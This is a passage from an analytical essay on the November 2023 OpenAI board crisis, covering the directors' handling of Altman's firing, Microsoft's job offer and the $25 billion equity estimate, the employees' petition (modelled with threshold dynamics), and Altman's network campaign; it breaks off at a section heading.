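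Murati could have told her colleagues that she shared many of the directors' concerns, which would have influenced them far more than anything Toner or McCauley said. But the directors should have asked whether she was willing to do this before they fired Altman. Asking her would have added little risk, since she already knew that Sutskever wanted Altman gone. If she had refused, they could have waited or chosen someone else.

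It is unclear how much the directors told Murati about their reasons. Mowshowitz, relying on Hagey, says the board did not explain the firing to her when it asked her to take over, and Murati testified that she pressed the directors to justify it more fully. But early on Monday morning she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". So they did eventually explain themselves to her, though probably not until the weekend was nearly over.

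Nadella had a similar complaint. He testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors about why they had fired Altman, and he called their handling of it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He also thought they should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

The directors had a good reason to give Microsoft only 10 to 15 minutes' notice, because Nadella was close to Altman and might well have warned him or tried to stop the vote. They had much less excuse for having no answer ready when Nadella asked why they had fired Altman.

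Three reasons have been put forward for their silence:

- **Fear that Altman would act first.** This explains why the directors said nothing before the vote. By Friday afternoon it no longer applied.
- **Protecting sources.** Hagey reports that the directors felt they could not reveal how much had come from Murati. This was a good reason to withhold the screenshots. It doesn't explain why they kept quiet about things they had experienced themselves, such as the release of ChatGPT or the false claim about McCauley. It also can't explain why they would have withheld their reasons from Murati.
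- **Legal risk.** Accusing Altman of a specific lie in public might have led him to sue, and a vague statement was safer. Toner also said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic, Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported. But the directors could have briefed Nadella and OpenAI's executives in private, at much lower risk than publishing an accusation.

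On Sunday the directors issued another statement, saying that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They again gave no example, which was probably their clearest mistake, because they had already seen two days of angry reaction to their first statement.

The way they framed the charge also made the evidence harder to use. They accused Altman of not being candid with the board, but most of Sutskever's memo was about how Altman treated executives. The examples that best fit the charge were the ones Toner and McCauley could have described from their own experience.

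### Would a better-run firing have lasted?

Mowshowitz thinks the firing was justified and that the directors lost because they handled it badly. In his view Altman "won because the opposition played badly, not because he played so well". The argument has some force, because the directors could have done something about each of the main complaints. Murati wanted a better justification, Nadella wanted an answer, and the staff complained in their letter specifically about the process.

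If the directors had secured Murati's support in advance, confirmed the GPT-4 Turbo story with Kwon, and given Nadella and the executives four or five examples on Friday afternoon, Altman would still have objected, but he would have had to answer specific claims. Instead, he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to reports that reached McCauley. Without another explanation, many employees would have found that easy to believe.

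There is also good reason to doubt this would have been enough. The examples the directors could safely share were not very dramatic. ChatGPT had been a huge success, so employees might not have cared that the board learned about it late. The startup fund sounds like a technicality, and an argument over who said what about Toner would have looked like boardroom politics. The GPT-4 Turbo story was more serious, but if Kwon had backed Altman's version or called it a misunderstanding, the directors would have been worse off than if they had said nothing.

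People who criticized the board's process may also have had other motives. Employees who stood to lose money, or who liked working for Altman, had good reason to say that the board had explained itself badly, because that sounded better than saying they wanted him back whatever he had done. Nadella wanted a stable partner run by someone he knew, and a convincing list of Altman's faults would not have changed that.

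Much of the evidence has since come out, in Toner's 2024 interview and then at the trial, and Altman has kept his job. This suggests that the details were not shocking enough to make everyone who heard them insist he go. It is only a weak test, though, because a different board was in charge by then and Altman was far more secure.

Murati's support would probably have made the biggest difference. She led OpenAI's research, product and safety work, she knew the evidence, and the staff trusted her. If she had backed the directors, they might have kept enough senior people to get through the first few days. A better explanation without her support would probably only have delayed their defeat.

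No preparation could have stopped Altman from campaigning to return once he knew he had been fired, or stopped employees from quitting to follow him. The directors could make leaving look less justified, but its appeal to employees depended on their other options, and by Sunday night Microsoft had offered Altman and his team jobs.

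## How much leverage did Microsoft's job offer give Altman?

Microsoft began working on the offer less than a day after the board fired Altman. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free to talk. Altman answered that he was on a call with the board, so Nadella asked him to call afterward and said he had "one idea."

By 8:25 that evening, Microsoft had legal papers ready for a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence). Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, saying the company could file the papers as soon as the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", Smith wrote, according to the texts that GeekWire reviewed. Altman replied "kk".

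At this stage the job offer was a contingency plan. Smith wrote that Microsoft was ready "if that's the direction we need to head", and the staff probably knew nothing about it. But Altman knew, so he went into Sunday's talks with an alternative. Nadella was mediating those talks and had already prepared to hire one of the two sides if they failed.

The talks over Altman's return failed, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear as interim CEO. That night, Nadella (2023) announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. He also wrote that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. Microsoft would therefore be working with OpenAI's researchers whether they stayed or followed Altman.

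Nadella presented the move as settled, and Altman later wrote that he had decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft. But CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says* reported that he was still negotiating his return to OpenAI on Tuesday, so he was willing to reverse whatever he had decided on Sunday.

### What the staff knew when they signed

Some employees stayed up all night debating what to do after they heard that Altman was not coming back, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The letter they sent on Monday came after Nadella's announcement, since in it they said they might join "the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary", as quoted in FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*.

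The staff also wrote that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Nadella's public statement had not gone that far, so someone must have told them privately, but it is unclear who.

More than 700 OpenAI employees had signed the petition (Fortune, 2023) by the time Microsoft publicly promised to match their pay. On Tuesday Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told OpenAI's staff on X that he had seen their petition and that each of them had a role at Microsoft "that matches your compensation", according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*.

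So nearly everyone signed with the promise of a job but no public promise about money. They may have expected Microsoft to match their pay, or been told privately that it would. Scott's post can't have prompted the letter, but it may have affected how seriously the directors took the letter on Tuesday, when they settled.

### What the $25 billion would have bought

On Monday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella an estimate that paying OpenAI's employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's stake. *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026) summarises the texts, which came out in Musk's lawsuit. Lightcap was helping to estimate the cost of the employees' departure while he still worked for a company that the board controlled.

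The $4 billion difference was the value of Sutskever's vested profit participation units. Lightcap probably priced them separately because nobody knew whether Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, would also move to Microsoft.

Accounts differ on what the $25 billion covered. GeekWire describes it as Microsoft's calculation, which Nadella confirmed in his deposition, and says it would have matched employees' pay and unvested equity. But it would have been odd for Lightcap to add Sutskever's vested units if he had counted only unvested units for everyone else. Lightcap more likely meant everything employees held, vested or not.

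The technology commentator Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, suggests that the total is unsurprising because share sales at the time valued OpenAI at $29 billion, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. The sale then pending valued the company at $86 billion. Siegler's explanation also requires the employees to have owned all of OpenAI, which they did not, since Microsoft alone had a claim to 49% of the profits.

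The estimate makes much more sense at the higher valuation:

| | If OpenAI was worth $29 billion | If OpenAI was worth $86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' share without Sutskever ($25 billion) | 86% | 29% |
| Sutskever's share ($4 billion) | 14% | 5% |
| All employees' share ($29 billion) | 100% | 34% |

These percentages are rough because the units were not ordinary shares, but a third of the company is a plausible stake for its staff. Siegler added a note to his article after readers doubted that Sutskever could own more than a tenth of OpenAI.

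The $25 billion comes to an average of about $32 million for each of 770 people, though a few very large holdings would have raised that average. The total was also nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

Siegler points out that Microsoft might also have had to pay OpenAI's other investors to avoid lawsuits, and to arrange compensation for Altman, who held no units. He puts the full cost at $30 billion to $35 billion.

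Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). Microsoft would not necessarily have paid this in cash or all at once. On the Monday after Altman was fired, the semiconductor analysts Patel and Nishball guessed that employees would get Microsoft stock that vested over several years (*Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, 2023).

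### What Nadella wanted

Nadella has consistently described the offer as his second choice. "In a world of bad choices," he said in his deposition, hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing". He added that the worst outcome would have been everyone leaving for Microsoft's competitors.

He gave the jury the same explanation. He testified that what began as "a bunch of people leaving" had turned into talk of a new company, according to Field's live coverage for The Verge. He named Google and Musk's company xAI as other places those people might have gone, according to Courthouse News, and said that Microsoft "wanted to hang on to the band".

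So Nadella ranked the outcomes roughly like this:

1. Altman and the staff stay together at OpenAI.
2. They move together to Microsoft.
3. They start a rival company or scatter among Microsoft's competitors.

Nadella had reason to describe the offer as defensive, because Musk was suing Microsoft for helping to take over a charity. But the ranking fits Microsoft's interests at the time. Microsoft had taken what he called a "massive dependency" on OpenAI, GeekWire reported, and its products ran on OpenAI's models. Late on Sunday, it was reportedly still trying to get Altman reinstated. When the directors refused, Microsoft's share price risked falling sharply when markets opened, and according to Fortune (2023), the announcement would probably spare the company the worst of it.

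Nadella told the court that he wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees", according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). This is harder to accept than the rest of his testimony, because offering every employee a job at Microsoft weakened the board's control over them. The offer could only have helped a board that was prepared to take Altman back.

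Nadella also denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. This may well be true, but he didn't need to. Once he had promised jobs to the people the board depended on, the directors could see that those people could leave for Microsoft if the board refused to bring Altman back.

### Could Microsoft have taken in the whole company?

Microsoft had the computing power that a new AI company would have lacked. Patel and Nishball estimated that Microsoft would buy more than 400,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, during 2024. They thought it could give the new team some of the computing it had planned for OpenAI.

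Microsoft's licence also gave it the trained GPT-4 model, so the team would not have had to rebuild the model. If Microsoft could freely use OpenAI's training data and code as well, Patel and Nishball thought the researchers could carry on almost where they had left off. If not, they expected a delay of four to six months. They thought an independent start-up would have lost more than a year and struggled to find enough computing power. These were quick estimates made by outsiders during the crisis, but the difference is large enough that they could be quite wrong and Microsoft would still have been the faster option.

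Hiring OpenAI's staff was also safer for Microsoft than withholding computing power or suspending the next instalment of its investment, both of which Nadella could have threatened to do, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI might have sued over either, but its staff were free to resign.

Microsoft still had good reasons not to want to carry out the offer. Doing so would have cost it $25 billion or more and damaged a company in which it had already invested heavily. Fortune (2023) warned that an emptied OpenAI might be unable to meet its obligations to Microsoft, which was selling OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. Even a six-month delay would have given Google and Anthropic time to catch up.

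Regulators would probably have objected too. The CMA opened an inquiry merely because of Microsoft's part in Altman's return, so it would surely have looked at Microsoft hiring nearly everyone at OpenAI. Siegler thinks regulatory concerns were one reason Microsoft preferred Altman's return to OpenAI. On the day Altman returned, Meyer (2023) took a similar view of the result in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

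It is harder to judge how many of the staff would have moved. They had signed a statement that they "may choose to resign", which did not commit them to leaving. Moving would have meant giving up the cash from the tender offer for whatever Microsoft eventually gave them. There is little direct evidence that employees were reluctant to join Microsoft, but the board gave way before they had to decide.

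Altman clearly preferred to go back to OpenAI. On Tuesday Smith warned him that a proposed settlement term leaving his future largely up to Summers was "too risky". Altman said he would accept it anyway: "it's bullshit but i want to save this". If running a lab inside Microsoft had seemed just as good to him, he would have had little reason to take that risk. According to California Insider, he later testified that he returned because he cared about the mission and the people.

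Microsoft could therefore probably have taken in a large part of OpenAI, at great expense and with some delay, but neither Nadella nor Altman wanted it to. The directors might have tried to exploit that reluctance by refusing to negotiate. But once employees started resigning, Nadella would have had to choose between hiring them and watching them go to Google or a new rival, and by his own ranking he would have hired them.

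### How an offer nobody took up could still work

According to Luciano-Adams's report from the trial, Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and all the other employees "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the charity's mission. She said the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave en masse, and that this gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back.

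Toner's account is the best evidence that the offer affected the outcome, because she was one of the directors deciding whether Altman could return. She also had a motive to emphasize the offer, since losing to Microsoft is less embarrassing than losing through poor preparation. The timing is consistent with her account, as the directors turned Altman down on Sunday, before the announcement, and accepted his return on Tuesday. But the employee letter arrived within hours of the announcement, so the timing alone can't separate their effects.

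Toner's two remarks describe two ways the offer could have worked. The first concerns the employees' threat to leave, which had force only if the board believed it. A researcher who left OpenAI on their own would have lost colleagues, computing power and unvested units. Microsoft was offering to take everyone, under the same leaders and with plenty of computing power, which made the threat much more believable.

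The second way concerns what each side would be left with if negotiations failed. Before the offer, the directors could imagine OpenAI's staff scattering among several companies, or spending a year or more getting a start-up going. Either would have been terrible for OpenAI, but neither would have immediately recreated its research programme elsewhere. After the offer, the directors had to expect most of the team to resume its work within months inside Microsoft, where the charity would have no say. A director who had fired Altman to keep AI development under responsible supervision could reasonably conclude that standing firm would now achieve the opposite.

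A simple calculation shows how these two effects combine. Suppose a director gives a score to each possible result:

- S if the board stands firm and the staff stay,
- R if Altman returns,
- L if the board stands firm and the staff leave.

Let p be the chance that the staff leave if the board stands firm. Standing firm is worth (1 − p) × S + p × L on average. The director should stand firm only if this is more than R, which means p must be below (S − R) / (S − L).

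As an invented example, say S is 100, R is 40 and L is 0. The director should stand firm as long as p, the chance of a mass departure, is below 60%. If Microsoft's offer makes a departure worse for the mission, so that L falls to −50, the limit drops to 40%. If the offer also raises the director's estimate of p from 30% to 70%, standing firm goes from clearly sensible to clearly foolish. The calculation changes if the director believes people would move to Microsoft, even if nobody does.

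By Monday, well-informed outsiders did believe it. Patel and Nishball were already writing of a "mass exodus" to Microsoft. Sutskever changed sides that day and later said it was because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed", according to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). He gave no sign that Microsoft in particular had changed his mind, but its offer made his fear more reasonable.

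The offer may also have given OpenAI's other investors a stronger reason to want Altman back. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had said publicly that he was willing to fund a new company led by Altman and Brockman. Fortune noted on the Monday that he and the other venture investors could not do that if the two men worked at Microsoft. The investors would have been left with stakes in an OpenAI that had lost its leaders.

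### What the offer can't explain

The revolt had started before Microsoft offered anyone a job. Brockman, Pachocki and several other researchers resigned on Friday, before Nadella texted Altman about his idea. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported Brockman's testimony that he and the others who quit began planning a new company with Altman, and that a start-up within Microsoft became an option only after Nadella called. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

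By Saturday night, Patel and Nishball wrote, most of the staff had publicly supported Altman and Brockman, including Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge. "Most" may be an exaggeration, but many people had clearly taken sides before Nadella announced the job offer. The directors had also begun discussing Altman's return on Saturday, so they were already under enough pressure to negotiate.

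Other companies were also trying to hire OpenAI's researchers. On Monday, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and Nvidia executives were recruiting too. Individual researchers would have had no trouble finding work, but Microsoft's offer gave them a way to leave together and keep working for Altman.

Without Microsoft, Altman would still have had a loyal staff and investors willing to back a new company. The directors would have faced a serious threat of resignations, but a slower and less certain one. They might have waited a week or two to see how many people would give up their units for a start-up that had no computers yet.

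## Why did nearly all employees threaten to leave, and how much did the share sale matter?

OpenAI's staff sent the employee letter on Monday 20 November, hours after the directors had replaced Murati with Shear. They wanted the current directors to appoint two new lead independent directors and then all resign, and they wanted Altman and Brockman back. For the new seats they suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former director who had left earlier that year. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* has the full text.

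Under the bylaws, only directors could elect new directors, so the staff had to ask the board to choose its own successors. Sutskever was still on the board when he signed the letter, so he was calling for his own resignation.

The threat was ambiguous. The staff wrote that they "may choose to resign", but two sentences later said they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands.

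Most of the letter is about how the directors had behaved. The staff complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations, despite many requests. Murati had texted Altman early that morning that the directors had explained all their reasons to her, but both statements can be true if the directors explained them orally.

The staff also wrote that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The directors had a legal point, because their duty was to the charity's purpose and the company was only a means to it. Employees whose jobs and savings depended on the company had good reason to be alarmed.

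In the letter, the staff neither praised Altman nor denied that he had misled the board. Employees could therefore sign it whether they admired him or only thought the directors had handled the situation badly.

### How the letter spread

On Sunday night, dozens of employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, and Altman answered several of them with heart emojis, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Employees had cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and crowded into backyards around the Bay Area to make speeches about what to do next. So many people then tried to sign the letter that they temporarily crashed Google Docs, Brockman recalled in *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*.

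Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the staff's letter, but she did not say which firm or how she knew. If she was right, the letter was less spontaneous than it looked, though an investor who helped write it could not have made hundreds of employees sign.

Reporters gave different numbers of signatures mainly because they counted at different times. Shontell reported more than 500 at 8:39 on Monday morning, San Francisco time, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported 738 by 2:10 that afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 by the end of the day. Wolfe (2023), in *OpenAI Basically Unionizes*, reported 749 on Tuesday morning.

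The usual figure of 745 is slightly lower than the last two, and it is unclear why. A few people may have signed twice or changed their minds, or someone may have miscounted. The difference matters little, because all the figures from Monday afternoon onwards are 96% or 97% of about 770 employees. Some of the 25 or so employees who did not sign were probably travelling or could not get into the document, so a missing signature did not necessarily mean opposition.

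### What employees owned

Employees stood to lose mostly profit participation units, which are claims on OpenAI's future profits. Sherwood News compares these units to profit interest units, an existing form of pay that works much like equity.

In practice, employees could sell their units only when OpenAI let investors buy them. By the autumn of 2023 it had done this twice, in mid-2021 and between April and June 2023, according to a CNBC article that Newsio reposted. The second sale valued OpenAI at about $27 billion, The Information reported. Thrive's tender offer valued the company at $86 billion, so a unit would sell for roughly three times as much as it had six months earlier.

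Thrive and other investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of holdings, and possibly more, from employees and existing investors, according to The Information. Former employees could also sell. In at least two of OpenAI's first three sales, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees up to $2 million, according to the CNBC article. If the same $10 million limit had applied, 100 people could have sold the full $1 billion.

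Some current employees may not have been able to sell any shares. Fortune (2024) reported that in a December 2024 sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank, OpenAI let people sell only if they had received their stock more than two years earlier. It is unclear whether the same rule applied in 2023.

### What the firing did to the sale

The tender offer was due to end in early December, and the investors had not yet sent any money when the board fired Altman. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they no longer expected a sale, or expected a lower price. The South China Morning Post reported that people had been offering private blocks of OpenAI shares at a valuation above $100 billion the week before, but that this market dried up on Friday.

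A person with knowledge of Thrive's plans said that on Monday it was still preparing to buy the shares, on the assumption that it could get Altman back to OpenAI. Shontell thought the deal was "as good as dead" without him.

When employees signed, they could easily have known that the sale probably depended on Altman's return. The Information had updated its article on Saturday night to report that the sale looked safe because OpenAI's staff were working to bring him back.

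The share sale resumed almost as soon as Altman returned. OpenAI gave employees an extra month, until 5 January, to decide whether to take part, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023). The deal was complete by 17 February at the original $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Employees who wanted to sell got the planned price about two months late.

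### How much was at stake for one person?

Lightcap estimated that employees' equity was worth $25 billion, or about $32 million each on average. If employees had sold all the shares in the $1 billion tender offer, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each, or 4% of what they held on paper.

If the firing had only stopped the sale, employees would have kept 96% of their holdings and could have hoped for another sale later. They had much more to fear from a fall in OpenAI's value. If the valuation had halved, they would have lost $12.5 billion on paper, more than twelve times the size of the sale.

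The tender offer therefore mattered more for the price than for the cash. Before it, employees could only guess what their units were worth. Now investors were about to buy at a valuation of $86 billion, and the firing threatened that price three weeks before the deadline.

The directors could have waited until the sale had closed, which would have removed one obvious grievance, but employees would still have had most of their wealth in OpenAI. Altman had also been trying to get Toner off the board, so the four might have lost their majority in the meantime. And they would have been letting investors buy shares at an $86 billion valuation while secretly planning to fire the chief executive, which would have been hard to defend afterwards.

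The average of $32 million is misleading because a few people held so much. Sutskever's $4 billion stake, which was not part of the $25 billion, equalled the average holdings of more than 120 colleagues. According to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider article, a typical pay package included about $2 million of equity over four years, which is about a sixteenth of the average.

A later sale gives a better idea of how stock was spread among employees. In October 2025 more than 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of nearly $11 million each. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Those 75 received about a third of the money, and the others averaged about $8 million. Holdings were even more unequal than these sales, since the limit stopped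 the largest holders from selling more.

Many of the people who signed probably had nothing to sell in 2023. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time of the spring sale, so at least 370 of its 770 employees in November had joined since then. Even if all 25 non-signers were newcomers, about 345 newcomers signed. Normally, no part of a new grant vested in the first year, and employees usually can't sell units before they vest.

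Those newcomers still had a financial reason to want Altman back. A $2 million grant made when OpenAI was worth $27 billion would have been worth about $6.4 million at $86 billion, if units rose in line with the valuation. But they were not going to receive that money in December, so the tender offer alone can't explain why nearly half the company signed.

### Which outcome was best for employees?

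An employee deciding whether to sign had to think about what colleagues would do as well as what the board would do.

| Outcome | Thrive's purchase of units | Units not sold | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | Goes ahead at $86 billion | Keep their value | Same job, same colleagues |
| Staff move to Microsoft | Lost | Microsoft replaces them, if it matches their value | Same leaders in a much larger company |
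| Board holds out and most staff stay | Delayed, cheaper or lost | Probably worth less | Same job under Shear |
| Board holds out and most staff leave | Lost | Worth very little | A company without most of its researchers |

Altman's return was financially the best outcome for almost anyone who held units. Moving to Microsoft looked like a reasonable second choice, but employees had no contract, and some doubted that Microsoft would match their pay. The worst outcome was to stay at OpenAI while everyone else left.

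Employees gave up almost nothing by signing the letter, compared with resigning. Signing made Altman's return more likely and did not oblige anyone to resign, so an employee could sensibly sign without having decided whether to go to Microsoft.

### Money and loyalty

Some employees signed for the money. One told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. A former employee still in touch with the staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked".

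Wccftech also reported that most employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft, and that some felt pressure to sign. Wccftech, DailyAI and Best of AI were all summarising the same Business Insider article, so their reports do not corroborate one another. That article relied on a few anonymous people, who could speak reliably about their own motives but had to guess at everyone else's.

The best evidence of loyalty is that Pachocki and several other researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. They gave up their unvested units and risked their place in a sale that was about to close. They sacrificed much more than they would have by signing a letter, so their commitment to Altman and Brockman was probably real. But only a handful resigned then, and many of the people who signed the letter on Monday may have been much less committed.

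### Anger at the board

Many employees were frustrated that the directors had told them so little about why they fired Altman. They repeated this complaint throughout the letter, and after the previous three days they had good reason to make it.

However, the South China Morning Post reported that Shear had promised to hire an independent investigator to look into the firing. If employees had mainly wanted an explanation, some should have been willing to wait for the results, but nearly all still demanded that the directors resign. They may have stopped trusting any process the directors were involved in, or the lack of an explanation may have been only part of their complaint.

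### Fear of being left off the list

Toner gave a less flattering explanation in her 2024 interview, saying that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had lost her board seat partly because of the letter, so she had a motive to think people had not signed it freely.

Her claim is plausible because the signatories gave their names. In a company of 770 people, it would have been easy to work out who had not signed, and by Monday afternoon very few people had not. If Altman returned, those few would be working for someone they had visibly failed to support.

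Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later fired, said he was pressured to sign the letter but didn't, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*. Colleagues can apply plenty of pressure just by asking several times whether someone has signed, so this doesn't mean that Altman or anyone close to him made threats.

Employees who didn't sign the letter later left OpenAI at a higher rate than those who signed early. A late leaked copy of the letter had 702 names. By September 2024, at least 19 of the 68 employees missing from that copy had left (28%), compared with at least 24 of the first 505 signatories (5%).

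That could be a sign of retaliation, but disagreement with the company is a simpler explanation. Many of the employees who didn't sign were on the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. They were more likely than most to sympathise with the old board and to dislike the direction OpenAI took afterwards. This disagreement could have led them both not to sign and to leave.

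### Saving OpenAI

Other employees wanted Altman back because they thought OpenAI would collapse without him. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that Altman's return had seemed "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". She supported his return only because she feared OpenAI would otherwise end up inside Microsoft, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

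Campbell testified for Musk in 2026, after leaving OpenAI unhappy with how it treated safety work, so she had some reason to play down any enthusiasm she had felt for Altman. But her explanation makes sense for a safety researcher, since the charity would have had no say over work done inside Microsoft.

Campbell worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, Piedmont Exedra reported, but the staff had demanded that the old directors resign. Someone with her views could support the letter while regretting one of its main demands, because the alternative looked worse.

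Sutskever too testified that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. He also had $4 billion in units that would have lost most of their value if OpenAI had collapsed. He may have been thinking only of the company, but his testimony can't settle whether money also mattered, because either motive would have led him to sign.

Altman's return protected most employees' money, their team and the organisation they had joined, so selfish and idealistic employees could easily make the same choice. Microsoft's job offer had a similar effect. Employees who liked the idea of working there could sign the letter because the offer made it safe to threaten to leave, and those who hated the idea could sign in the hope of never having to go.

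### Did the staff know what leaving could cost them?

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, according to an excerpt that the software developer Willison quotes.

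Altman apologised and said he had not known that OpenAI could take back former employees' equity. But Vox then published documents he had signed that allowed the company to do so, Windows Central reported. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan later raised the terms in a letter to him.

These terms made leaving riskier than it looked. If OpenAI could take vested units as well as unvested ones, a long-serving employee might lose all their units by joining Microsoft. In principle the directors could have used this against the staff, since they controlled the company that managed the units, but doing so would have made it much harder to win back anyone's trust.

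Probably few employees knew about the terms in November 2023, though there is no direct evidence of how many did. People who had left could not warn their former colleagues without breaking the agreement. Altman had signed the 2023 agreement on employees' stakes on their behalf, so it bound them even if they had not read it. Vox reported uproar among the staff when the terms came out, which suggests that most had not known about them.

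So the terms probably had little effect on who signed. They would have mattered far more if people had started resigning and received the exit paperwork. Microsoft would then have had to persuade them that it would replace their vested units as well as their unvested ones.

### How a few signatures can become hundreds

Employees also influenced each other. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter describes how this can lead nearly everyone in a group to act, even if they don't all feel equally strongly. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have acted.

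Suppose ten employees are deciding whether to sign a letter, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first signs unprompted, then the employee with a threshold of 1 signs, then the employee with a threshold of 2. Nobody else signs, because there are only three signatures and everyone else needs at least four.

Then another company guarantees all ten a job. Signing is now less risky, so each threshold falls by one, except the one that was already zero. Two employees sign immediately and a third follows. Two more were waiting for three signatures, so they sign as well, and this time the signing continues until all ten have signed.

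| | Thresholds | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| No job guarantee | 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 |
| Job guarantee | 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

The ten employees think the same of their board and chief executive in both cases. They are only slightly more willing to sign in the second, but the number who sign rises from three to ten. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that opinion had changed dramatically.

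Several circumstances around the real letter could have started a chain like this. Staff believed Microsoft had a job for everyone. Murati and Sutskever signed early, which would have reassured people worried about getting into trouble. News outlets also reported the rising total during the day, so employees could see how many colleagues had signed.

The chain could also have stalled if Murati had defended the board and refused to sign. Many people with moderate thresholds might then have waited to see what others did, and without them, too few colleagues would have signed for the most cautious employees to join.

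Nobody measured the employees' thresholds, so we can't use the model to prove that this is what happened. The number of signatures rose by more than 230 between 8:39 on Monday morning and 2:10 that afternoon, which fits a chain reaction but would also fit a group of people who had all decided overnight and were delayed by problems with Google Docs.

The directors could see that nearly everyone had signed the letter, but they too could not tell from the 745 signatures why people had signed or how many would actually leave. An employee ready to start at Microsoft the next morning had signed the same words as one who was bluffing or afraid to be left out.

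## What did Altman's personal network do?

After the directors fired him, Altman could no longer give orders at OpenAI. But he knew most of the people whose cooperation the directors needed, and he began appealing to them from his house in San Francisco's Russian Hill. Dozens of people, including some OpenAI employees, went there that weekend, according to the journalist Eric Newcomer, quoted on the blog mjtsai (2023).

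Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the campaign in The New Yorker in April 2026. Altman brought in Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and Chris Lehane, a communications consultant who had worked for Airbnb and later took a senior job at OpenAI. Former staff and a team of lawyers also helped. Lehane encouraged Altman to use social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. Altman insisted several times that every director who had voted to fire him should resign.

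Altman also reportedly told Murati that his team was doing opposition research on her and the people responsible for his removal. He has said he doesn't remember telling her this. If he did, he was pressuring the executive the directors most needed.

The venture capitalist Ron Conway, founder of SV Angel, was the other main helper. In a January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that he was "reasonably confident OpenAI would have fallen apart" without Conway and Chesky, who had worked around the clock, according to Fortune (2025). They advised him, used their contacts to solve problems and stopped him from making several mistakes. Altman was thanking friends, so he may have exaggerated, but he had little reason to invent the help, since it makes his return look less like a spontaneous uprising.

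### Getting their story out first

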